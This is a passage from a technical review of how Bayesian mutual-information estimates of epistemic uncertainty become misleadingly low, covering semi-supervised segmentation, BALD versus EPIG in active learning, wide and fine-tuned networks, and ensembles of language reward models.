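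The table gives the AUROC for several scores. The ensemble and the first two dropout rows are baselines that appear to have used only the labelled images.

| Score | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten, mutual information | 0.554 | 0.629 | 0.527 |
| Ensemble of ten, predictive entropy | 0.603 | 0.629 | 0.608 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
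| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| Dropout with semi-supervised training | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.705 |
| Feature score, labelled images only | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| Feature score, consistency on all pixels | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Feature score, consistency on certain pixels | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |

The semi-supervised dropout network, the model most relevant to flattening, had a higher AUROC than both dropout baselines in London and the New Forest, and a lower one than both in Scotland. If training had removed the useful differences between pixels, all three values would have fallen towards 0.5. The estimates could still have dropped overall, because AUROC depends only on their ranking.

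On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), the semi-supervised dropout network scored lower than mutual information from the dropout baseline in all three regions. In Scotland, the scores were 0.592 and 0.744. But AUPR depends on the share of pixels the network classifies correctly as well as on how well the uncertainty score ranks them. A random score would get an AUPR equal to that share. Williams and colleagues treat both measures as independent of the share of correct pixels, which is true only of AUROC. The lower AUPR could therefore come from less accurate classification, worse uncertainty scores or both.

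Training for consistency on every pixel left the feature score about as good as it was without unlabelled images. The large gains came only when the method excluded the uncertain pixels. This fits the concern that a consistency loss can create unwarranted agreement, although the feature score measures distance, not disagreement between sampled models.

Williams and colleagues also describe a clear case of flattening in their feature score. When they used the consistency loss alone, the features of all unlabelled images tended to collapse onto the averages of a few classes. The two copies then nearly always got the same class, whatever the image showed, and the threshold could no longer separate certain from uncertain pixels. They prevented this by adding losses that spread the features and the class averages apart, and by using different final layers for the two copies.

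The ensemble baselines' poor results show that a score can fail even when the model is trained without unlabelled data. In Scotland, the ensemble's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.861 when the researchers replaced Cityscapes with a larger and more varied set of labelled driving scenes. For mutual information from dropout, it rose only from 0.725 to 0.739.

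Wang (2023), in *Exploring Probabilistic Models for Semi-supervised Learning*, compared dropout with neural processes, which learn a distribution over functions. In semi-supervised segmentation, the neural process was more accurate, gave better uncertainty estimates and ran faster. But both models used unlabelled data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that data on either one.

### BALD with a frozen encoder

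In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a model should learn what it can from unlabelled data before labels are acquired. Otherwise it starts with avoidable epistemic uncertainty, and BALD uses labels to remove it. On this view, a lower mutual-information estimate can be an improvement, provided that labels are most useful for the inputs with the highest remaining estimates.

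The semi-supervised models had an encoder that was pretrained on unlabelled images and then frozen, so only a small prediction head was trained on the labels. One reason to freeze the encoder is that BALD predicts the effect of an exact Bayesian update, which retraining a whole network seldom resembles. Freezing it also makes active learning faster. On CIFAR-10, a round took 29 seconds on average, compared with 42 minutes for a fully supervised network.

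| Images | Encoder | Pretraining method | Head | Label budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Small convolutional network | SimCLR | Random forest | 300 |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | Small convolutional network | β-TCVAE | Random forest | 300 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-18 | MoCo v2 | Random forest | 300 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Vision transformer | MSN | Dropout network | 1,000 |

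SimCLR, MoCo v2 and MSN train an encoder to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, while β-TCVAE trains it to compress images and reconstruct them. The sampled models were the decision trees in a random forest, each grown with some randomness. Every run started with two labels per class, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times.

On MNIST, dSprites and CIFAR-10, the semi-supervised models were more accurate than fully supervised ones. But BALD did not reliably improve on choosing images at random, and sometimes did worse. Its success also depended on the encoder. Of the four combinations of encoder and head tested on MNIST, BALD clearly beat random choice only in the two that used SimCLR, and not with a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing images.

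The random forests make these results harder to interpret. Each fully grown tree puts all its probability on one class, so the trees' average entropy is zero and the mutual information equals the predictive entropy. If 60 trees predict "cat" and 40 predict "dog", the estimated mutual information is 0.673 nats, even if the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell. The paper notes that BALD and maximum entropy sampling are equivalent for these heads. BALD therefore loses its main advantage, the ability to avoid noisy examples. This probably matters little for MNIST, where few digits are ambiguous, but it means the experiments with forests don't test whether mutual information works better than total uncertainty.

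One of the alternative heads for MNIST was a small neural network with a Laplace approximation. To narrow its posterior, the researchers raised the likelihood of the labels to a power equal to the number of parameters in the head. The head had a hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs, so the power was over a thousand, which has the same effect as counting each label over a thousand times. The size of the mutual-information estimates depends heavily on this power, though BALD uses only their ranking.

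### Information about predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues' explanation for BALD's failures is that it looks for information about the parameters, much of which may be irrelevant to the predictions that matter. They compared it with the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), a score they had introduced in 2023. EPIG measures how much a label $y$ for a candidate input $x$ would reveal, on average, about the label $y_*$ of a typical test input $x_*$:

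$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\big].$$

EPIG can never exceed BALD. To prove this, consider how much $y$ reveals about $y_*$ and the parameters $\theta$ together. The chain rule for mutual information allows us to count the parameters first or the test label first, with the same total:

$$I(y;\theta \mid x) + I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*, \theta) = I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*) + I(y; \theta \mid x, x_*, y_*).$$

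The first term on the left is the BALD score. The second is zero, because the model treats the labels of different inputs as independent once the parameters are fixed. The last term on the right is a mutual information, so it can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*) \le \mathrm{BALD}(x),$$

and averaging over test inputs gives $\mathrm{EPIG}(x) \le \mathrm{BALD}(x)$. The gap between them is the information about the parameters that the label would still provide to someone who already knew the test label.

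Suppose a model has to learn whether each of two mushroom species is poisonous, starting from even odds for both. The common species makes up 95% of the test mushrooms and the rare one 5%. Labels are correct 80% of the time for the common species and 95% of the time for the rare one. Learning about one species gives the model no information about the other.

| Species to label | BALD (nats) | EPIG (nats) |
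|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.193 | 0.063 |
| Rare | 0.495 | 0.019 |

BALD selects the rare species because its labels are more reliable. EPIG selects the common one because it matters for most of the test set. BALD's choice is poor here even though its estimates vary considerably.

With the same encoders and heads, EPIG convincingly beat random choice where BALD had failed to. This supports Bickford Smith and colleagues' explanation. It is also evidence that the sampled heads did not agree about everything, because EPIG relies on the same disagreement between heads as BALD and must be zero for any input where BALD is zero.

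The comparison doesn't rule out BALD scores that are high and equal across inputs, though, because EPIG can still distinguish such inputs. If labels for both species were correct 95% of the time, BALD would be 0.495 nats for each species, but EPIG would be 0.360 nats for the common species and 0.019 nats for the rare one. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured how accurate the semi-supervised models became, not how their BALD scores varied across the pool. The histograms in their comparison of 10 and 10,000 MNIST labels came from fully supervised networks.

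### Messy pools and ImageNet

Standard image datasets are unusually favourable to choosing images at random for labelling, because people have already removed most of the irrelevant images and balanced the classes. To imitate a messier pool, Bickford Smith and colleagues asked models to distinguish only 1s from 7s, or cats from dogs, while the pool still contained all ten MNIST or CIFAR-10 classes. During training, the other eight classes formed a single class called "other". When images are chosen at random, about four fifths of those labelled belong to this class.

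BALD and EPIG both gave especially large gains over random choice on these pools. The pretrained models' BALD scores must therefore have varied enough across the images to pick out useful ones.

The ImageNet experiment had the same difficulty on a larger scale. The researchers sorted 253 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into ten groups, such as birds, boats and fungi, and put the remaining 747 into "other". The pool contained the same number of images from each original class. Only six of those classes were boats, so a random sample of 1,000 images would include about six boats and 747 images from "other". The test set, however, consisted mainly of images from the ten named groups.

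EPIG did much better than random choice and also outperformed six methods from outside Bayesian active learning, including three designed to cover the whole range of images. BALD and EPIG both chose a larger share of images from the named groups than random choice did. The ImageNet head was a dropout network, so BALD did not reduce to predictive entropy here. Its selection of more images from the named groups is therefore better evidence about mutual information than the random-forest results are.

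All of these models had a frozen encoder and a head that learned only from labels, so the results don't show whether BALD would work if training also applied a consistency loss or pseudo-labels to the head's samples.

### Conflicting results in vision and language

Earlier experiments with BALD in semi-supervised models, reviewed by Bickford Smith and colleagues, also gave conflicting results. On language tasks, BALD worked well for classifying social-media posts, identifying relations between things named in a text, and several kinds of text classification, but in a study of language reward models, no selection method improved on random choice. In vision, BALD helped with segmentation, but in four papers on image classification it was sometimes better and sometimes worse than random choice. In four other papers that covered a range of selection methods on images, none reliably beat random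 choice once the model had used unlabelled data.

Differences in the data may explain some of the conflict, since curated pools make random selection look better than it would in practice. The design of the random baseline matters too. *Translating Active Learning from Theory to Praxis for 3D Biomedical Segmentation* (Lüth) found insufficient evidence that existing uncertainty-based methods beat improved forms of random selection on 3D medical scans. However, a new uncertainty-based method that also balanced the classes and added noise to its choices reduced the labelling needed on four further datasets.

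### The same test with and without pretraining

The experiment by Lüth and colleagues is the most useful of the indirect ones because they ran BALD on the same datasets with and without SimCLR pretraining. They used a ResNet-18 and drew 50 dropout samples. On CIFAR-10, the small budget ran from 50 to 500 labels, the medium from 250 to 2,500, and the large from 1,000 to 10,000. Budgets for the other datasets also depended on the number of classes.

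The table shows BALD's lead over random choice in percentage points, calculated from each method's average over three runs. The measure is roughly the accuracy averaged over the whole labelling process. For the traffic and skin images, every class counts equally towards accuracy.

| Images | Small, no pretraining | Medium, no pretraining | Large, no pretraining | Small, pretrained | Medium, pretrained | Large, pretrained |
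|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | −3.4 | −2.2 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Traffic | −2.6 | 2.7 | 8.2 | −8.0 | −3.8 | −9.3 |
| Skin lesions | −1.9 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

On average, BALD led by 1.8 points without pretraining and trailed by 0.8 points with it. The traffic images account for most of this reversal. When they are excluded, BALD led in both cases, by 1.6 and 0.8 points respectively. Many of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs.

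Pretraining therefore often made BALD less useful, but a lack of variation in the estimates doesn't explain the pattern well. If the estimates differed only by sampling noise, BALD would choose nearly at random and should do about as well as random choice. On the traffic images, it did 4 to 9 points worse than random choice, so it must have systematically selected unhelpful images, perhaps because of small differences between very low estimates. But on the skin images, BALD with pretraining was the best of the five selection methods at every budget.

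Part of the problem is that BALD scores images one at a time but usually chooses them in batches. The images with the highest scores may all resemble each other, so labeling one would make the rest less informative. Lüth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with pretrained networks. At 1,500 labels, BALD reached an accuracy of 49.4% with batches of 50 images and 46.0% with batches of 500. Random choice reached 49.9% and 49.8%, respectively.

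Smaller batches removed nearly all of BALD's disadvantage. With 4,500 labels and batches of 500, however, BALD still trailed random choice, at 55.9% against 60.0%. The researchers did not test batches of 50 at that stage, so redundancy within the batches could also explain this gap.

Kong, Jeon and colleagues suggest another reason to expect smaller gains from active learning in semi-supervised models in *A Neural Pre-Conditioning Active Learning Algorithm to Reduce Label Complexity*. A new labelled example gives a supervised model both an image and a label, but a semi-supervised model already has the image and gains only the label. Some of BALD's lead without pretraining may therefore come from finding useful images, which a pretrained encoder has already learned from. In that case, pretraining would shrink the lead even if the mutual-information estimates were as good as before.

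### FixMatch

Lüth and colleagues did not run BALD with FixMatch, which trains a network on its own confident pseudo-labels, because they could not add dropout without making the network less accurate. BALD's results with pretrained encoders don't settle how it would perform with FixMatch. They did test FixMatch with three selection methods that don't need sampled models: predictive entropy, Core-Set (which tries to cover the range of images) and BADGE (which looks for varied images that would change the network most).

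| Images | Budget | Random | Entropy | Core-Set | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 93.3 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Medium | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 57.1 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Medium | 63.1 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | Small | 69.7 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | Medium | 73.6 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 76.2 |

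On CIFAR-10, random selection already averaged more than 93% accuracy, which left little room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, random selection beat all three methods at both budgets. Active selection gave a sizeable gain only on the unbalanced dataset. Selecting by entropy also helped on that dataset at the medium budget, so FixMatch had not removed all the useful variation in total uncertainty.

Kong and colleagues also evaluated active learning with FixMatch, and adjusted the pseudo-labels to keep the classes balanced. They found that some selection methods did worse than choosing examples to label at random. Core-Set, which doesn't use uncertainty, did worse than random selection on CIFAR-100, so a poor result with FixMatch is weak evidence of a flat estimate.

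Evidence is therefore missing for dropout samples from a single FixMatch network, where flattening seems most likely. An ensemble would avoid the difficulty with dropout, but training one would take a lot of compute. In Lüth and colleagues' experiments, a single FixMatch network took about 80 times as long to train as a supervised one.

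## When else does the estimate become nearly flat?

The mutual-information estimate can also become nearly flat in models that never use unlabelled data. It should do so when there are plenty of labelled examples, because the model has little left to learn. But a wrong model class, very wide layers, scarce data and shared pretraining can all lower the estimate while the model still has a lot to learn.

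### Ample data

Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, proved that mutual information tends to zero as the training set grows, under four conditions. In their setting, an index $z$ picks out one version of the model (one member of an ensemble, for example), and $\theta$ contains the trained parameters of all the versions. For a given input, the conditions are:

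1. Some setting $\theta^*$ makes every version predict the true probabilities.
2. Training converges to $\theta^*$ as the data accumulate.
3. Near $\theta^*$, small changes in $\theta$ cause only small changes in the predictions, for all versions alike.
4. No version gives any outcome more than $C$ times the probability that the averaged prediction gives it.

An ensemble of ten equally weighted models always meets the fourth condition with $C = 10$, since each model has a weight of one tenth in the average.

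At $\theta^*$ all the versions agree, so the mutual information is zero. The rest of the proof shows that it is also small nearby. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance between two predictions, which for a classifier is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If $p_z$ is the prediction of version $z$ and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$I(y; z \mid x) \le 2 M_C\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{TV}(p_z, \bar p)\big], \qquad M_C = \max\Big(1, \frac{C\log C - C + 1}{C-1}\Big).$$

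With $C = 10$, the factor $2M_C$ is about 3.1. If the versions are on average 0.01 from their mean, the mutual information is at most 0.031 nats. Conditions 2 and 3 make this distance tend to zero, so the mutual information also tends to zero. Under one more condition, Guilhoto and colleagues also proved that the average entropy tends to the true entropy of the outcome.

Unlike Jain and Bates's theorem, this one gives no rate, but it doesn't require the samples to come from a posterior. The result depends mainly on the first two conditions, and large networks don't strictly meet the second because their best parameters aren't unique. The conditions can also fail for inputs unlike the training data, where Guilhoto and colleagues expect the mutual information to stay high.

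They overstate the theorem when they say it confirms that mutual information "captures exactly the uncertainty data can resolve". The theorem shows that ample data make the estimate low, but not how often a low estimate means that the data were ample. Ten identical copies of one network would satisfy the theorem if the network converged to the truth, yet their mutual information would be zero from the first example onwards.

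### A wrong model class

A posterior assigns probability only to the models in the set being considered. If none of them is right, it usually concentrates on the one that fits best, and the sampled models then give the same wrong answer.

Suppose a mushroom is poisonous if it has a ring or white spots but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. A logistic regression with one weight for the ring and one for the spots can't represent this rule. Its best fit gives every mushroom a 50% chance of being poisonous. After 1,000 labels, the average entropy is about 0.69 nats and the mutual information about 0.0015 nats for every mushroom. The labels contain no noise, and with one extra weight, for having both features, the model could learn the rule from a handful of examples. But the usual reading of these two values is that the labels are pure noise and there is nothing left to learn.

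*DEUP* (2021) notes more generally that the spread among sampled models leaves out this kind of error, for instance when every member of an ensemble fails in the same way. It cites a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart about credible sets, which are ranges that should contain the truth with a stated probability. If the model class is wrong, these ranges can contain the truth less or more often than stated, so a wrong class doesn't always make the estimate too low. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) reports errors in both directions across several estimators when the model underfits a relation that varies both slowly and rapidly.

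Deep networks are flexible enough to avoid most of this problem, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, accept this but point to another source of shared error. Training on a finite dataset requires regularisation, such as weight decay, which pulls every network away from the truth in a similar direction. They call this error estimation bias. Sampling more networks doesn't reveal the bias, because every network shares it.

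Their demonstration uses a deep ensemble and the curve

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $x^4$. Between 0 and 0.4, the curve goes through about seven and a half waves with very little noise. The ensemble failed to recover the waves, but its members disagreed little there, and they predicted far too much noise.

This follows from the loss that Kendall and Gal used, because the squared error that the predicted variance learns to match includes any systematic error in the mean:

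$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

If every member predicted a flat line at zero instead of the waves, the predicted variance would be about 0.5, though the true noise variance at $x = 0.2$ is 0.0016. More data would eventually reveal the waves, so nearly all of this uncertainty is epistemic, but the formula counts it as aleatoric.

### Ensembles of ensembles

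*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from a case in which the estimate must vanish. A large number of models are divided into groups, and each group's average prediction is treated as that of a single model. As the groups grow, their averages all approach the same prediction, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

The chain rule for mutual information shows where the disagreement goes. If $G$ is the group that a model $\theta$ belongs to, then

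$$I(y; \theta \mid x) = I(y; G \mid x) + I(y; \theta \mid G, x).$$

The first term on the right is disagreement between groups, and the second is the average disagreement within them. Suppose half of all models predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05, as settings A and B did earlier, and we form many groups at random.

| Models per group | Between groups (nats) | Within groups (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0 |
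| 2 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| 4 | 0.114 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.452 |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 0.495. The models had no further training, so the last row reflects no more learning than the first. When the disagreement is small, the part between groups of $M$ models is about $1/M$ of the total.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. (He calls them ResNet-50s in a figure caption but Wide-ResNet-28-1s, a much smaller design, in the main text and appendix.) He divided them into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of 12, and measured the disagreement between groups on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The disagreement shrank steadily as the groups grew, and it slowly became less useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

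The experiment changes both the size and the number of groups, because larger groups mean fewer of them. By the variance approximation, $S$ groups of $M$ models give an average estimate of about $\frac{1}{M}\big(1 - \frac{1}{S}\big)$ times the true mutual information. Going from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12 therefore shrinks the average estimate 23-fold. A factor of 12 comes from averaging within groups, and a factor of almost two comes from having only two groups. The small number of groups may also explain the weaker detection. Shrinking every score equally would not change the ranking, but an estimate from two groups has a relative random error of around 140%, compared with about 30% from 24.

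Kirsch's simpler experiment avoids this problem by always using ten groups. He fitted small networks to four noisy points on a sine curve and varied the group size from 1 to 64 networks. The disagreement still fell steadily as the groups grew. Random forests behaved the same way.

### Wide networks

Kirsch's more ambitious idea, implicit ensembling, is that a single wide network may already work like an ensemble. Each layer sums the signals of many units, which could average out their differences much as an ensemble averages its members' predictions. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members' predictions would differ less.

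To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and he widened both layers by factors of up to 128. He used the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC measures how well mutual information separates clothing from digits.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
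|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×2 | 98.4% | 0.031 | 0.225 | 0.835 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×64 | 98.6% | 0.010 | 0.114 | 0.848 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The estimate fell by about three quarters on digits and by half on clothing between the narrowest and the widest networks. Real learning is unlikely to explain the drop, because accuracy hardly changed and none of the networks had been trained on clothing.

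Detection nevertheless improved slightly. The average estimate for clothing was about 6 times the average for digits in the narrowest networks and 11 times in the widest, so the two sets became easier to tell apart. The estimates did not become flat, but both averages fell, so a fixed threshold would have missed more and more of the clothing.

### Extracting sub-networks

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract the ensemble's members. Kirsch searched for ten sub-networks inside one network of width ×64, without changing its weights. Each sub-network keeps only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The search minimised the sub-networks' loss on the training digits, with a bonus for using different rows and columns from each other.

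The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Their mutual information detected clothing almost as well as that of an ensemble of narrower networks, but their predictive entropy detected it less well than the plain entropy of the wide network they came from.

Kirsch says the result is consistent with implicit ensembling but doesn't prove it. The search gives sub-networks a bonus for being different, so it may create some of the disagreement it finds. A larger bonus would presumably produce more disagreement, just as a higher dropout rate does.

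He also tried a method that involves no search. Many image classifiers compute features for each tile of a photograph and average them before the last layer. Without this averaging, the network makes a separate prediction for each tile, and these predictions can serve as an ensemble. For a ResNet-152 on new ImageNet photographs, mutual information between 49 tiles tracked the network's log loss better than its ordinary entropy did. For MaxViT, a vision transformer, mutual information did worse than entropy at every grid size, although a version that gave some tiles more weight did slightly better at most sizes. Tiles can also disagree because they show different things. If one contains the mushroom and the others contain grass, their disagreement is little evidence of whether the species is familiar.

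### Do infinitely wide networks agree?

Kirsch connects implicit ensembling to the theory of infinitely wide networks, and he calls the connection speculative. But he presents it as established theory that such "networks converge to identical predictive functions regardless of their random initialization", and this claim is wrong under the standard assumptions.

The standard result comes from Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. Suppose a very wide network starts with random weights and trains by gradient descent on squared loss until it fits its training inputs $X$ and their labels $Y$. Its final output for an input $x$ is

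$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\, Y \;+\; f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1} f_0(X).$$

Here $f_0$ is the output of the untrained network, and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random initialization, so the first term is also the same, but $f_0$ is still random. The last two terms cancel on a training input, so all the networks agree there, but they generally disagree on other inputs.

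The two-weight mushroom model makes this concrete, because the formula holds exactly for a linear model. Call the starting weights for the ring and the spots $a$ and $b$. Every training mushroom has both features, so its starting output is $a + b$, and the kernel factor for a mushroom with only a ring is 1/2. The random part of the trained output is therefore

$$a - \tfrac12(a + b) = \tfrac12 (a - b).$$

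If $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1, its variance is 0.5. This matches the ensemble's variance for the ring-only mushroom in the earlier comparison of sampling methods.

Lee and colleagues also found that the theory accurately described the variation across ensembles of finite-width networks. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) starts from the formula for the variance of an infinite ensemble and estimates that variance with a single model, which is useful only if the variance is not zero.

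Kirsch's statement may hold under a different scaling. In the standard theory, a layer with $n$ units multiplies their summed signals by $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the variance of the untrained output constant as the network widens. Some theorists use a factor of $1/n$ instead. The variance of the untrained output then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the untrained output stops contributing to disagreement at infinite width.

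The MNIST results fit the standard theory better. Between widths ×32 and ×128, the mutual information for clothing stayed at about 0.11 nats. Had it fallen in inverse proportion to the width, it would have dropped below 0.03. The comparison is only suggestive, because those networks were trained with dropout and a classification loss, which this formula doesn't cover.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

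Too little training data can also make the estimate low, when it should be high. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on subsets of CIFAR-10. Mutual information on the test images rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images, then fell as it grew further. The smallest training sets also gave the least informative estimates, because the values were similar for correctly classified and misclassified images.

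Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the amount of data and the size of the model together, using plain networks with two hidden layers. They tested both ensembles of ten networks and dropout at a rate of 0.5 with 30 passes. On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on small datasets, where they had expected a peak. They named this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because larger networks were somewhat more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data.

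Wimmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble fits this pattern, since its mutual information also rose when the training set grew from roughly 500 to 1,000 images.

With large networks and little data, the hole made mutual information worse than chance at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC below 0.5. Mutual information was also worse than chance in small networks with plenty of data, where the estimates were low for the familiar photographs and even lower for the house numbers. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for the second failure.

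The hole looks paradoxical because of two expectations: mutual information should fall with more data, and it should rise with more parameters. The first has a proof. Let $\mathcal{D}'$ be some further data. Once the parameters are fixed, these data reveal nothing more about the label $y$, so the chain rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\big[I(y;\theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}')\big] = I(y;\theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}) - I(y; \mathcal{D}' \mid x, \mathcal{D}).$$

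The last term can't be negative, so with an exact posterior, mutual information can't rise on average over data drawn from the model's own predictions. If it rises consistently, either the prior is badly wrong or the sampled models approximate the posterior poorly. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also attributes the problem to the posterior approximation and defends the measure itself.

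The second expectation is weaker, because extra parameters give a model more ways to fit the data but don't necessarily make its predictions more varied. Lee and colleagues describe a theory in which exact Bayesian inference approaches a fixed distribution over predictions as networks get wider. A larger network could therefore have about the same true mutual information as a smaller one, so it is less paradoxical for the estimate to fall as the network widens than as data becomes scarcer.

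Fellaji and Pennerath left the cause of the hole to future work, but one possible cause is undertraining. Their plain networks made 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data regardless of its size, so networks trained on a tenth of the data received about a tenth as many updates. Networks whose predictions are still nearly uniform agree with one another, and de Jong and colleagues saw the same kind of underfitting on toy data.

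### Fine-tuning from one checkpoint

Practitioners now rarely train large networks from scratch. They fine-tune a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a pretrained network's weights. In an ensemble of fine-tuned networks, several members often start from the same checkpoint.

These members disagree so little because, in the formula for wide networks, the disagreement between separately trained networks comes from $f_0$, the output at the start of training. If every member starts from the same weights, $f_0$ is the same for all of them, and so is the random part of the final output. In the two-weight model, all the members would have the same $a - b$ and agree perfectly about the ring-only mushroom.

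Real members differ a little more than this, because each sees the examples in a different order and usually gets a new last layer with random weights. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) describes members as usually settling in the same loss basin, a region of similar weights that all fit the data well. Averaging such members improves predictions much less than averaging networks trained from scratch.

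Zhou and colleagues instead paired a large fine-tuned network with a much smaller one that had its own pretraining. The pair usually had better accuracy and uncertainty scores than the large network alone, with only 10–20% more computation. This suggests that separate pretraining leads to different mistakes, though the two networks usually differed in architecture too. They measured uncertainty using the confidence of the combined prediction, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to mutual information.

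Agreement among fine-tuned networks may partly reflect real knowledge. Pretraining could have taught all of them that two mushrooms belong to the same species. But if the checkpoint's features confuse an edible species with a poisonous one, the networks fine-tuned from it will probably confuse them too. De Jong and colleagues found much lower mutual information in a fine-tuned ensemble than in networks trained from scratch, but that result doesn't show whether the fine-tuned networks shared knowledge or shared a mistake.

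### Reward models

The best-documented case involves reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train these models on comparisons in which a person chose the better of two answers, then use the scores to train the language model. Disagreement among reward models could show which comparisons to collect next, or which scores not to trust.

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They copied one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new last layer with random weights, and fine-tuned every layer on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each copy, they randomly either counted each comparison twice or left it out. In the active-learning test, they selected 4,096 comparisons to train a model with 417 million parameters, each from 16 random candidates. Selecting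 the comparisons on which the copies' predictions differed most worked no better than selecting at random.

To test whether the disagreement itself was the problem, they trained another model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They trained the ensembles on labels drawn from these probabilities, so they could measure the ensembles' true errors. The rank correlation between disagreement (the variance of the predicted probabilities) and error was 0.25 with 3 copies and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

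Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing the copies with an ensemble of separately pretrained models. A correlation of 0.36 is also less bad than it seems. Even a perfect estimate predicts only the typical size of an error, and individual errors vary by chance, so the correlation would still be well below 1.

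*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) seems to contradict this result. Its ten reward models scored the same answers quite differently, with an average variance above 4 on each of four sets of test prompts. The main text describes the models as independently trained, but according to the appendix they shared everything except their last layers. The researchers partly trained one model with 2 billion parameters, froze all but its last layer, added nine more last layers, and then trained the ten last layers, each with 2,048 weights.

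This disagreement may come mostly from the random starting weights. With the learning rate and number of steps that Banerjee and colleagues report, training could move each weight by at most about 0.02, roughly the size of the starting weights in a typical layer of this kind. Sharing a checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee a low estimate, but a high estimate can be as uninformative as a low one.

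They also used the variance when training language models, strengthening the penalty for departing from the original model wherever the reward models disagreed. The resulting models varied less in the reward they received. But if the variance is usually above 4, the penalty is usually several times as strong as in the ordinary method, and a stronger penalty could reduce the variation even if the disagreement contained no information.

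*RewardUQ* (2026) compares a broader set of methods: ensembles of small networks on top of a frozen language model, ensembles of adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify every layer), dropout before the last layer, and a Laplace approximation for a linear last layer. No method was best in every case. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. The two methods with a frozen base did much better when the base had already been trained on about 26 million preference comparisons than when it was a general-purpose language model. Gains shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger ones.

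These results reflect the combined quality of predictions and confidence ranges, so they don't isolate mutual information. *RewardUQ* multiplies each model's disagreement by a constant to get a range, so uniformly low disagreement would do no harm if the constant were large enough. It also trains its ensembles of small networks with a penalty that keeps each member close to its own random starting weights, to stop the members from becoming too similar. The members of each ensemble share one pretrained language model, so these results don't test Gleave and Irving's explanation either.

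## How can a misleadingly low estimate be recognised and repaired?

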